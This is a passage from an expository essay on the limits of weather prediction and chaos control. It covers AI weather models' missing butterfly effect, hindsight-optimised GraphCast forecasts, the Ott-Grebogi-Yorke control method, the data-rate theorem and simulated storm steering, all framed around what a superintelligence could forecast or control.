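Palmer argues that if small motions are unpredictable, no fixed formula can give their exact effect on larger ones. Since 1999, modellers have therefore been adding randomness to the parts of weather models that represent clouds and other features too small to simulate directly, and most models now include some.

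### AI models without butterflies

Most AI weather models are neural networks that contain no equations of fluid motion. Developers train them on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network takes in the current state of the atmosphere and outputs the state some hours later, usually 6 or 24. To forecast further ahead, the forecaster feeds each output back in as the next input.

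AI models can outperform the best physics-based models on common measures of error for forecasts up to ten days ahead, according to Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*. Once trained, they also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Leading forecasting centres have begun to use them, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has developed its own. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI models do poorly on unprecedented kinds of extreme weather.

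Meteorologists often judge how far ahead a forecast is useful by correlating its predicted departures from normal weather with the actual departures. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and by convention a forecast stops being useful when the correlation falls below 0.6. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the AI model Pangu-Weather stays above that level for 9.3 days when forecasting the pressure pattern in the middle of the atmosphere. AI has made forecasts better and produces them with far less computing, but it has not extended everyday forecasting past two weeks.

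Pangu-Weather forecasts well but does not reproduce the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig (2023) used it to run several forecasts from starting states that differed very slightly. The differences grew slowly from the beginning, whereas in a physics-based model they grow explosively at first.

In a 2026 study, Selz and Craig repeated the test with six AI models and compared them with ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. They started from 26 June 2021, a day of strong storms over North America, and shrank the usual differences between starting states to a thousandth of their size. In ICON's finest version, with a grid spacing of 2.5 km, the energy in the differences between forecasts then grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. The AI models Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast growth.

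GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, and some of the others did show fast growth, but in the wrong places. The differences appeared as noise scattered fairly evenly over the map, whereas in ICON they grew where it was raining. Selz and Craig think the noise probably came from rounding and other numerical errors on graphics chips. When they ran two of the models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, on ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared.

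Selz and Craig then varied the size of the starting differences and ran the models for 45 days. They defined the forecast horizon as the time the differences took to reach a quarter of their eventual maximum. As the starting differences shrank, ICON's horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days, but the horizons of Pangu-Weather and Aurora kept lengthening at a steady rate, as if better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. The tests used a single starting date, but they covered the whole globe and so included many kinds of weather.

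Ensembles from newer AI models are harder to judge. Chen and colleagues tested four of them, with 50 forecasts from each, all starting on the same June date. At scales of about 4,000 km and above, the spread among the forecasts grew much as it did in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. At about 400 km, the spread in three of the models was already near its maximum at the start, so it had no room to grow rapidly. The fourth, an ensemble version of NeuralGCM, began with less than a tenth of ECMWF's spread and should have caught up quickly, but didn't. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models do not reproduce the butterfly effect well, but the evidence at about 400 km comes mainly from one model.

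Their other, clearer finding is that the three models without a physics-based core did not transfer energy from small motions to large ones in the expected way, even though they had realistic amounts of energy at each scale. In two of them, energy piled up in the small motions. A model can produce good forecasts and realistic-looking weather while getting an underlying process wrong, and the usual error scores do not reveal the problem.

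### Why leaving out detail can improve a forecast

Selz and Craig suspected that the training data caused the missing butterfly effect, since models with very different designs all lacked it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this idea and concluded that the training data leave out small and fast motions, which explains both the missing butterfly effect and much of the models' forecasting skill.

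Hassanzadeh and colleagues began with a simplified system, also devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. The slow variables stand for large weather patterns and the fast ones for small-scale motions such as those in clouds. They trained 12 networks of the same design, changing only the data. Some networks received only the slow variables at widely spaced times, which is roughly the kind of data real AI weather models receive about the atmosphere, while others received every variable at every time step.

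The network with the complete data showed rapid error growth resembling the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network with the coarsest data. In the coarsest-data network, errors in the slow variables grew at about an eighth of the true rate. That network had learned the average influence of the fast variables without simulating them, so it had no small, fast-growing errors to spread to the slow variables.

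Physics-based models, by contrast, generally improve as modellers add detail, because they depend less on rough formulas for what happens inside each grid box. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that the gains for large-scale forecasts diminish, partly because the added small motions bring fast-growing errors of their own.

The researchers then looked for the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes as four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With 24-hour steps, the model had 9.3 days of useful skill and showed no sign of the butterfly effect. With 1-hour steps, tiny differences grew much faster, in a way that resembled ICON, and useful skill fell to 2.0 days.

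This comparison supports the explanation less firmly than the simplified system does. A two-day forecast in 1-hour steps passes through the network 48 times, while a nine-day forecast in 24-hour steps passes through it only 9 times, so errors from any flaw in the network have many more chances to build up in the two-day forecast. Pangu-Weather's developers intended the short-step networks only to fill the gaps between longer steps. The 1-hour network also produced too much variation at the smallest scales. Hassanzadeh and colleagues say that the rapid growth is not necessarily the real butterfly effect.

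Their strangest evidence comes from networks trained to work out yesterday's weather from today's. One network stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward-running counterpart. This should be practically impossible for a physics-based model, because friction and mixing erase detail, and calculating them in reverse makes every small error grow very quickly. The networks can do it because their training data had already lost most of the detail that would have caused this error growth.

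So a forecaster who cares only about large patterns can do better by leaving out the small ones. But the real atmosphere still has those small motions, and they will eventually carry it away from the forecast. An AI model in which tiny errors grow slowly may make excellent forecasts but still be a poor guide to how far ahead anyone could forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are more cautious, because much of what scientists believe about the butterfly effect comes from physics-based simulations, which have flaws of their own.

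### Forecasting 27 days ahead with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim's study is the most direct challenge to the two-week limit. They asked whether some starting state would have let GraphCast forecast the real weather much more than two weeks ahead.

The researchers took the reanalysis for a given date as the first guess at the starting state and ran GraphCast forward from it. They compared the forecast with the actual weather and calculated how to change each number in the starting state to reduce the error. Then they changed the numbers slightly and repeated the process many times. They fitted only two days of weather at first and lengthened the period in stages, because fitting the whole period at once is a much harder search.

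Vonich and Hakim did this for two starting times a day throughout 2020, 732 in all. Adjusting the starting states reduced the squared error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. The typical size of the error therefore fell by about 63 per cent.

They fitted a subset of 61 dates over a longer period of 32 days. After 15 days, the error in these forecasts was about as large as the error in the ordinary forecasts after five days. Forecasts of the mid-atmosphere pressure pattern stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days, and some statistically detectable skill remained until day 33.

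No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find the starting states. They acknowledge this and describe their result as an existence proof. They also define the limit of predictability as the time after which no adjustment to the starting state can reduce the error. Most researchers instead define it by how long two nearly identical states stay similar, which is closer to a forecaster's problem, since a forecaster can't tell which of many similar states is the true one.

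On average, the adjustments were about as large as the errors that normally remain in an estimate of the atmosphere's state, and they strengthened the tropical circulation in a way that matches known weaknesses of the reanalysis. Adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the forecast error by only 1 or 2 per cent, so nearly all the benefit came from changes specific to each date.

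The adjustments also had to be extremely fine. For periods beyond two weeks, Vonich and Hakim had to switch from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 64-bit. The 32-bit arithmetic was too coarse, even though it keeps about seven significant digits, more than any weather station records when measuring temperature.

Chaos may even have made the search easier. GraphCast is chaotic. Small errors in it double about every day once their growth becomes steady, so a tiny change to the starting conditions can almost completely alter its forecast for three weeks later. Someone who already knows what weather occurred can use that sensitivity to push the forecast towards it. The adjusted starting conditions might then compensate for GraphCast's own faults, so we might learn little about the atmosphere from them.

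Vonich and Hakim checked for this by giving the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather. If the adjustments had only corrected mistakes about the atmosphere, they should have helped both models about equally. At four days, they reduced GraphCast's error by 62 per cent and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent, which was Pangu-Weather's largest gain at any range. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. The test put the adjustments at a slight disadvantage, because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of GraphCast's two starting times and uses a different grid. Still, much of the improvement seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

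Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes their original result look weaker. This time they adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting state, again using the later weather. Over 36 dates in 2017, adjusting only the start reduced the ten-day forecast error by 79 per cent, adjusting only the model by 76 per cent, and adjusting both by 80 per cent. In one version they corrected the model with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, equal to about 0.004 per cent of its size, and still removed 71 per cent of the error at day ten. If such a small change to the model can reduce the error nearly as much, a large improvement from adjusting the start is not good evidence that the start was what needed correcting.

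Vonich and Hakim then tried to separate the two kinds of error by using Pangu-Weather as a check. They changed the starting state only if the change improved both models' forecasts. If it improved only GraphCast's, they corrected GraphCast instead. With this rule, the new starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent instead of 79, and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent instead of 14. The gap between the two reductions shrank from 64 percentage points to 10.

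Testing the changes in Pangu-Weather probably removed much of the compensation for GraphCast's faults. But the 21 per cent improvement is not an independent result, because Vonich and Hakim chose the changes partly by how much they helped Pangu-Weather. Both models also learned from the same reanalysis and may share its errors. A fairer test would use a third model and separate observations, and Vonich and Hakim call for a similar test.

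In a last experiment, they gave GraphCast a new correction for each day of the forecast, which reduced the error by 87 per cent. They warn that a correction this flexible may only fit the particular weather that occurred. They also say the result makes them less certain that the 30-day forecasts point to a longer natural limit.

Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this question, and the follow-up strengthens their case. Vonich and Hakim could still be right that small errors affect the largest patterns only weakly. To show this, someone would have to find better starting states without looking at the later weather and use them to forecast more than two weeks ahead.

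### How much a better forecaster could gain

Weather supports Heninger and Johnson's argument about superintelligence better than pinball does, because a forecaster only observes the weather, while a pinball player can redirect the ball with flippers. The prediction horizon therefore directly sets the limit on a forecaster's skill.

Forecasts can still improve before they reach that limit. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that making starting errors ten times smaller would extend skilful forecasts for the middle latitudes from roughly nine or ten days to about 15. A superintelligence might get part of the way there by extracting more from existing observations, and further by designing better instruments. It might also discover better ways of ignoring detail, as AI models already do to some extent. Five extra days of warning would help anyone planning an evacuation or running an electricity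 grid. But unless the physics-based simulations are badly wrong, no superintelligence could predict whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon three months from now.

An AI whose plan depended on the weather that afternoon would have to guess. It would do better to choose the date only a week ahead, when an ordinary forecast would be good enough.

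## Stabilising chaotic systems with small corrections

Since 1990, physicists have used small, well-timed corrections to keep chaotic laboratory systems in regular motion for hours or days. Small corrections are enough because a tiny change to a chaotic system soon has a large effect, which is also why long forecasts fail.

### The method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke

A chaotic system never settles into a repeating cycle by itself, but it passes close to many such cycles. On the three-disk pinball table, a ball launched exactly along the line between the centres of two disks would bounce back and forth forever. In practice the slightest error grows at least fivefold with each bounce, so the ball soon leaves the line. Physicists call a cycle like this an unstable periodic orbit, and a chaotic system typically has infinitely many.

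Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, proposed holding a system on one of these orbits. The orbit is already a possible motion of the system, so the controller only has to cancel small departures from it. Their method has five steps:

1. Let the system run freely and record its state once per cycle. The places where it nearly repeats itself reveal the unstable orbits.
2. Choose the orbit that gives the best performance.
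3. Measure how fast small departures from that orbit grow, and how far the orbit shifts when an adjustable parameter, such as a voltage, changes slightly.
4. Leave the system alone until it wanders close to the chosen orbit.
5. Change the parameter slightly so that the next pass lands on the orbit, or on a path that leads into it. Repeat this every cycle.

In a system with several variables, departures from the orbit grow in some directions and shrink in others. This makes the last step easier, because the controller only has to cancel the growing part and the rest shrinks on its own. The method also doesn't require the system's equations, since a long record of a single measured variable can be enough to carry out the first three steps.

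### A worked example

Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, explain the method with the logistic map, a rule that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into a new one:

x → r x(1 − x)

When r is 3.8, x wanders chaotically between about 0.18 and 0.95. This range contains one fixed point, 1 − 1/r, or about 0.737, where x would stay forever if it ever hit that value exactly.

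Suppose x is close to the fixed point, and let e be the distance between them. To find the next distance, differentiate the rule with respect to x and to r. At the fixed point the slopes are r(1 − 2x) = −1.8 and x(1 − x) = 0.194, so a small change δr in the parameter gives

next e ≈ −1.8e + 0.194 δr

Without control, the error grows by a factor of 1.8 at each step and switches sides. The controller wants the next error to be zero, which requires

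δr ≈ (1.8/0.194) e ≈ 9.3 × (x − 0.737)

If x is 0.740, the next values without control are 0.731, 0.747, 0.718, 0.769, 0.675, 0.834 and 0.526. With control, the formula raises r from 3.8 to about 3.829 for one step, and x lands within 0.0001 of the fixed point. A second correction, about a fortieth the size of the first, brings x within a ten-millionth of it. After that, the controller needs to make almost no changes unless something disturbs the system.

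The formula holds only near the fixed point, and the controller may be able to change r only by a limited amount. If that limit is 0.05, control can start only when x is within 0.05/9.3, or about 0.005, of the fixed point. If x were equally likely to be anywhere in its range, it would land in that window about once in 70 steps. Halving the limit halves the window and doubles the average wait.

The operator can also choose a different orbit. With r at 3.8, the map has an unstable cycle that alternates between 0.374 and 0.889. To switch to it, the operator turns off the control, waits for x to come near either value, and applies a new formula. Ott and colleagues thought this flexibility could make chaos an advantage. A small change to a system with one stable cycle only shifts that cycle slightly, while a chaotic system has many cycles to choose from.

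Some of those cycles will be more useful than the chaos. Ott's encyclopedia article *Controlling Chaos* (2006), which shares its title with the 1990 paper, gives the example of a chemical reactor whose output varies chaotically. Under suitable conditions, the reactor's average output is a weighted average of what it would yield on each of its unstable cycles, so some cycles must yield more than the chaos does. The best cycles are usually short, and short cycles are also the easiest to find.

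### Pyragas's delayed feedback

In 1992 the physicist Kęstutis Pyragas proposed a method that needs less preparation. The controller continuously compares the system's present state with its state one period earlier and applies a push proportional to the difference. On the desired orbit the two states are equal, so the push vanishes. The operator must know the orbit's period and choose the feedback strength, but doesn't need to know where the orbit lies.

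The logistic map shows what this convenience costs. To hold x at the fixed point, add k times the latest change in x to each new value. The error then follows

next e ≈ −1.8e + k(e − previous e)

and it dies away for any k between 0.4 and 1. With k = 0.6 it shrinks by about 22 per cent per step on average, whereas Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's formula removes nearly all of it at once. If errors grew more than threefold per step, no value of k would work. None would work either if errors grew without switching sides, because the difference between successive states is then a poor guide to where the fixed point is.

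Delayed feedback is useful when there is no time to calculate corrections. Boccaletti and colleagues describe its use on an electronic circuit running at about 10 million cycles a second. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) instead adapts the 1990 method to fast systems by calculating each correction one or more cycles before the controller has to apply it.

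### From a metal ribbon to a rabbit's heart

William Ditto and colleagues carried out the first experiment with the 1990 method later that year. They clamped the bottom of a thin magnetic metal ribbon, 10 cm long, and placed it in an oscillating magnetic field, which changed its stiffness and made it sway chaotically. By adjusting the steady part of the field once per cycle, they kept the ribbon swaying regularly for more than 200,000 cycles, or about 64 hours. According to Boccaletti and colleagues, no correction exceeded 9 per cent.

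Other laboratories soon controlled very different systems. In a chaotic diode circuit, corrections of about 0.5 per cent were enough to hold short cycles. Cycles more than 20 times as long needed corrections of about 10 per cent, which visibly distorted the orbit. Another group held a chaotic chemical reaction in a simple cycle for about 28 minutes and then in a double cycle for 35.

Singer and Bau built a physical version of Lorenz's fluid by filling an upright ring-shaped tube with liquid, heating the lower half and cooling the upper half. The liquid circulated and reversed direction at irregular intervals, much as in Lorenz's three equations of 1963. When they adjusted the heater in proportion to a temperature difference across the ring, the chaotic reversals stopped. Knill's bound for Lorenz's equations allows the fluid to turn either way, but this experiment kept it to a narrower range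 of behaviour using only a thermometer and a heater.

The experiments also had practical problems. One group stabilised the strongly chaotic green light from a laser, but lost control whenever the power supplied to the laser changed, and had to retune the controller. A later version of the controller tracked such changes automatically. Researchers controlling a piece of rabbit heart could make the next beat come early but could not delay it, so they could correct errors in only one direction. They still held an irregular heartbeat close to a three-beat cycle.

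None of this required much intelligence from the controller. The circuit and laser experiments used simple electronics that compared a signal with a reference value and sent out a pulse. The scientific difficulty was finding a suitable orbit and a parameter that affected it.

### A cheap route to a comet

A controller can also use sensitivity to move a system to a new state, which physicists call targeting. In the pinball model, a shift of an atom's width decides whether the ball hits a particular disk 12 bounces later. Someone who could predict those bounces could choose the outcome with a push that small.

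NASA used small corrections to steer a chaotic system before the theory had a name. In 1982 its scientists wanted to send a spacecraft to the comet Giacobini–Zinner, which was due in 1985, but a new launch would have been expensive. ISEE-3, a probe launched for another mission, was still in space with a little fuel left. The combined gravity of the Earth and Moon makes a spacecraft's motion chaotic, so small burns at the right moments could put the probe on very different paths. NASA found a complicated route that ended with a pass close to the Moon's surface, and this pass threw the probe out of the Earth–Moon system. It became the first spacecraft to meet a comet. Ott writes that the mission depended on the chaos, since the probe did not have enough fuel for a more direct route.

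This kind of steering works unusually well in space. Astronomers know the equations of motion and the positions of the Earth and Moon very accurately, almost nothing disturbs the spacecraft, and errors take days or weeks to grow, which leaves time to track the spacecraft and correct its course. Those corrections matter because the sensitivity that magnifies the effect of a small burn would also magnify any error in it.

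### How much measurement control needs

Chaos does impose a minimum price on control, and engineers can state it exactly for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. The data-rate theorem gives the least information about the system's state that must reach a controller at each step. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, credit this version to Nair and Evans:

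R > Σ log₂|ηᵢ|

Here R is the number of bits per step, and each ηᵢ is the factor by which errors grow in one of the system's unstable directions. Some controller can stabilise the system if R is larger than the sum, but none can if R is smaller.

Suppose errors in one direction grow fivefold per step, the minimum rate in Heninger's pinball estimate, and the controller knows that the state lies somewhere in an interval of width 1. One step later the interval is 5 wide. A push can move the interval, but only a measurement can narrow it. Each bit of measurement halves the interval, so two bits per step cut it to 5/4, which is wider than before. After ten such steps it is more than nine times its original width. Three bits cut it to 5/8, so the interval shrinks with each step. The controller needs log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per step to keep the interval from growing.

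This is a modest requirement. If errors grew 50-fold per step instead of fivefold, the minimum would rise only to 5.6 bits. For the logistic map's fixed point, the minimum is 0.85 bits, which is less than a cheap digital thermometer provides in each reading.

The theorem also explains why feedback succeeds where open-loop control fails. In Lorenz's model, growing errors use up about 1.3 bits of information about the fluid's state per time unit, so keeping the fluid near a chosen path for 100 time units takes about 131 bits with either method. An open-loop controller needs all of them in its first measurement, which no instrument could supply, but a feedback controller can collect them a bit or two at a time.

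Controlling a chaotic system therefore requires a continuing supply of information. This would apply to a superintelligence too, since reasoning can't reduce the minimum number of bits needed to stabilise the system. But once the instruments supply enough bits, a simple circuit may be sufficient, and extra intelligence adds little.

The theorem leaves out some of what control requires, because it assumes a known system without noise and does not limit how hard the controller can push. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) shows that the required data rate also depends on how uncertain the system's constants are. The theorem also assumes a linear system, and real chaotic systems are nonlinear. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), the same formula gives the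 minimum data rate for holding a nonlinear system at an equilibrium, using the growth factors near that equilibrium. Keeping such a system inside a region, or bringing it back from anywhere, is a fundamentally different problem.

### Controllers that learn

The 1990 method requires someone to find an orbit and measure how the system behaves near it. Researchers are now using machine learning for more of this work, so far mostly in simulations.

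Brook, Bramburger and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Stabilisation of Unstable Periodic Orbits of the Three-Body Problem*, simulated a spacecraft moving under the gravity of the Earth and Moon. From short stretches of flight near a known unstable orbit, they fitted a formula that predicts each pass from the one before, and 55 data points were enough to do this. The orbit takes about 33 days, and errors grow 220-fold per circuit. One small change of velocity per circuit kept the simulated spacecraft on course for 17 circuits, and the first 14 corrections added up to less than a ten-millionth of a metre per second. On another orbit, where errors grow 480-fold per circuit, control lasted for more than 90 circuits.

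Control depended largely on where they measured and pushed the spacecraft. On the second orbit, they could control it at the point farthest above the Moon's orbital plane. At the opposite crossing, where the path swings sharply round the Moon and is over a thousand times more sensitive, the learning method found no usable formula and control failed.

The tiny corrections show that countering the instability itself takes little force, but a real mission would need more. Brook and colleagues used perfectly circular orbits for the Earth and Moon, left out other disturbances, and set no minimum size for a thruster's push. They propose a more realistic model as the next step.

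Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, does less well. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) tests three standard algorithms on the task in the worked example above, holding the logistic map at its fixed point with r = 3.8, using changes of up to 0.1. Training runs took about six hours each on a powerful graphics card. The paper also tests the algorithms on three other small chaotic systems, and concludes that such methods "still struggle here".

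Many of these programs learn by estimating how much reward will follow from each state, on the assumption that similar states lead to similar rewards. In a chaotic system, two states that differ only in the last decimal place can lead to very different rewards, so the estimates change abruptly between similar states and each new experience can disrupt them. Rudd-Jones and colleagues tried an algorithm that learns the whole range of likely rewards instead of only the average. This range changes more smoothly from state to state, much as a chaotic system's statistics are steadier than its path.

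This helped little on the logistic map, where successful control removes the chaos. It helped more when a simulated swimmer had to reach a goal by riding chaotic currents it could not suppress. But another algorithm, PPO, which adds some randomness to its actions, learned that task about five times faster and did at least as well.

These results are a poor guide to what a capable AI could do, because the algorithms started with no knowledge of the system. An AI that recognised the logistic map could use the 1990 formula and solve the problem with one multiplication per step.

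Learning looks more useful for systems that are too complicated for a simple formula. In *hyperFastRL*, Sapkota and San (2026) trained a controller for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a one-dimensional simplified model of turbulence. The controller pushed on the simulated flow through eight actuators spaced along the line. Conventional methods generally need a new controller whenever the outside forcing changes, but here one network generated the settings of another to suit the forcing. All three versions of the controller calmed the flow, though one became less consistent when the forcing went beyond the range used in training. The task was easier than what most real controllers face, because the controller received the state of the whole flow and the exact strength of the forcing. Sapkota and San note that learned flow controllers usually need more data than conventional ones and have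 weaker formal guarantees.

A controller can also aim to preserve a system's chaotic behaviour without choosing its path. In *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control*, Ravishankar, Restrepo and Skardal (2026) pushed a system in known ways and trained a small network to recognise the pushes from the system's response. The network could then detect when the system's constants had drifted, and a controller pushed the system to counteract the drift. In one test all three constants in Lorenz's equations fluctuated at random, and the controller kept the simulated fluid close to its usual range of motion.

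The errors grew as the constants moved further from their original values. Stronger corrections reduced the errors, but overly strong ones made the system unstable. Preserving chaos took more care than holding a simple cycle because Ravishankar and colleagues had to use gentler training pushes and a slower response to keep the system from growing out of control.

### Where small corrections fail

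Noise limits all these methods. In the logistic example, a random jolt larger than about 0.005 knocks x out of the window, and the controller must wait for it to wander back. Ott and colleagues simulated this in a two-variable system and found long regular stretches broken by bursts of chaos, which became rarer as the noise weakened. If control lasts 1,000 steps on average and the wait averages 70, the system is under control 93 per cent of the time. That may be fine for a chemical reactor judged on its average output, but not for a machine that a single burst could destroy.

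Measurement errors do similar damage. If the controller misreads x by 0.001, its correction leaves the next value off by 0.0018. If r can change by at most 0.05, the controller can tolerate persistent errors of just under 0.002 before it risks losing control of x.

The wait can become hopelessly long in larger systems. For the two-variable system, Ott and colleagues' formula implies that making the permitted corrections ten times smaller makes the average wait about 15 times longer. A system that had to come within 1 per cent of its target in each of ten independent directions would do so only about once in 10²⁰ steps if it wandered evenly. Targeting can shorten the wait by steering the system towards the orbit. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) showed that a simple version works even with noise, but only for systems that behave almost as if they had one variable.

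For each unstable direction, the controller also needs more data and some way of pushing against the instability. *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems*, by Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues, extended the 1990 method to systems with more variables. One adjustable parameter can sometimes handle several unstable directions by acting over several steps, but it cannot correct a direction it does not affect. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues still regarded the control of chaos spread over space, such as turbulence in a fluid, as an open question. Sapkota and San made progress on a small simulated case using eight actuators.

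Hidden variables cause a related problem, since two states that produce the same measurements may need opposite corrections. In a system with few variables, the recent history of one of them is often enough to tell such states apart. With thousands of independent parts, this would take far more history, and noise would blur the older readings.

Finally, corrections stay small only if the target is a behaviour the system already nearly follows. Ott warns that other targets may need large control signals even without noise. The logistic map with r at 3.8 often passes near 0.5 but never stays there, because 0.5 is not a fixed point. Keeping x at 0.5 requires cutting r to 2 and holding it there, a change 36 times as large as the biggest correction allowed in the worked example.

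## Steering storms

The ISEE-3 probe could reach a comet with a few small burns because its path was chaotic. Some meteorologists hope to steer storms in the same way. If a tiny disturbance can change next week's weather, a well-chosen one might weaken a hurricane or turn it away from a city. So far this has worked only in simulations, and the most realistic ones needed much larger forces than the butterfly effect suggests.

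### Von Neumann and Project STORMFURY

People often sum up the hope of steering storms with two sentences attributed to John von Neumann, a pioneer of computer weather forecasting: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Von Neumann probably never used those words. Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces them to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who was describing from memory a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950.

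Von Neumann's published plans relied on large forces. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he proposed spreading thin layers of coloured matter over ice fields so that the ice would absorb more sunlight and melt. He compared the cost to building the railways. He thought people might also "correct" hurricanes, or at least weaken them. He thought the main difficulty would be predicting the effects in detail, and he expected science to overcome it soon. Lorenz published his three equations eight years later.

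In September 1961, an aircraft carried eight canisters of silver iodide into Hurricane Esther's eyewall, the ring of tall clouds around the storm's calm centre (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025, *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*). Another aircraft then measured a drop in the energy of the winds nearby. Project STORMFURY continued this work from 1962 to 1981. Its scientists wanted silver iodide to freeze supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point. They expected the heat released to make new clouds grow outside the eyewall, causing the storm to spread out and slow down.

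STORMFURY never showed that seeding weakened hurricanes. In their 1985 history of the project, Hugh Willoughby and colleagues explained that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for seeding to have much effect. They also noted that unseeded hurricanes often grow a second eyewall and weaken for a while, as the scientists had expected seeded ones to do. The scientists had seeded only a handful of storms, and they couldn't forecast accurately enough to know what each would have done if left alone.

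### Hoffman's proposal

In 1977, as a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the meteorologist Ross Hoffman thought of using chaos to steer the weather, according to Time. In 2002 he proposed controlling the world's weather with a series of small, precisely calculated disturbances.

To calculate the changes needed to steer a storm, Hoffman borrowed a forecasting method called 4D-Var, which finds the starting state whose forecast best fits later observations. In *Controlling the evolution of a simulated hurricane through optimal perturbations* (2005), Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues adapted it to find the change to the present weather that would produce the weather they wanted. In a computer simulation, Hoffman used small changes in wind and temperature to shift the course of Hurricane Iniki, which had struck Hawaii in 1992.

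Most of the early studies of this kind could not show whether such control would work on a real storm. Sawada and colleagues explain that researchers treated a simulation without intervention as the truth and compared it with a simulation that included the intervention. This in effect assumes that the controller knows exactly what the weather would otherwise do, even beyond the prediction horizon.

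The growth law shows why this matters. Suppose that a controller's estimate of the atmosphere is wrong by δ, and that it applies a single nudge of size p. While both are small, chaos magnifies them by roughly the same factor:

(p·e^(λt)) / (δ·e^(λt)) = p/δ

A nudge a hundredth the size of the error will still have about a hundredth of the error's effect when the storm arrives. The controller can't tell whether the nudge will help, because the uncertainty in the storm's natural course is about a hundred times larger than the change the nudge makes. In a simulation where the starting conditions are known perfectly, the error is zero, so even the smallest nudge looks decisive.

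Sawada (2024), in *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method*, also points out that a study by Hoffman's group allowed only one intervention, so the controller could not correct its mistakes.

### Controlling a simulation through noisy measurements

Miyoshi and Sun (2022) designed a fairer test in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*. One computer run stands in for nature. The controller receives only noisy measurements of that run and has to act on its own imperfect forecasts.

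Miyoshi and Sun used Lorenz's three equations, and the controller's task was to keep the fluid turning in one direction. It repeated four steps:

1. Measure the three variables every 0.08 time units, each with a typical error of 1.4. Combine the measurements with earlier forecasts, which reduces the typical error to about 0.32.
2. Run three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the present state.
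3. If any forecast shows the fluid reversing, find another that does not, and calculate the difference between them.
4. Use that difference to choose the direction of a small push, and push nature at each of the seven time steps before the next measurement.

With forecasts about four swings long and pushes of size 0.05, the fluid kept turning the same way for more than 100 swings in 39 out of 40 runs. This happened in only 2 runs with weaker pushes of 0.02, and in 21 runs with much stronger pushes of 0.5.

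A push of 0.05 is less than a sixth of the error in the controller's estimate, so one push should rarely make a difference. But seven pushes in the same direction add up to 0.35, slightly more than the error, and the controller can keep pushing after the next measurement. Miyoshi and Sun checked this by leaving out the pushes that had not prevented a reversal by themselves. Without them, control with small pushes became much less reliable.

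Even with feedback, the controller needed forecasts. Control rarely worked with forecasts shorter than 2.5 swings, because a reversal takes about 2.3 swings to develop. The horizon formula, with a starting error of 0.32 and a tolerance of 10, gives a limit of about five swings, so the controller had enough warning to act, but not much to spare. Controlling a storm this way would also require forecasts that reach further ahead than the time interventions take to work.

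In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) prevented extreme values in a larger system, again with small pushes and incomplete measurements. But this was also a toy model, without clouds, oceans or storms.

### Removing water vapour from a simulated cyclone

Sawada and colleagues then applied the idea to a tropical cyclone, the general name for hurricanes and typhoons, in a realistic weather model. Their method, Ensemble Kalman Control, reverses a standard forecasting technique. Forecasters adjust a model until it matches nature, whereas control, as Miyoshi (2026) describes it in *Taming the Butterfly*, uses interventions to make nature match a chosen path of the model.

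The method treats the controller's goal as if it were a measurement from the future. Sawada and colleagues ran 100 forecasts one hour ahead, and then calculated how they would have to change the present state if an instrument had reported the desired pressure an hour from now. For a single target, the change at each point is

change = C / (V + R) × (target − forecast)

C is the covariance between the present value at that point and the predicted pressure across the 100 forecasts. V is the variance of the predicted pressure, and R sets how gently the controller acts. Suppose the target is 960 hectopascals (hPa), the average forecast is 955, V and R are both 1, and C is −0.2 for water vapour at some point. The formula gives −0.5, so the controller removes half a gram of vapour from each kilogram of air there. It makes this change in "nature" as well as in the computer, where a normal forecasting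 system would stop, and repeats the process an hour later.

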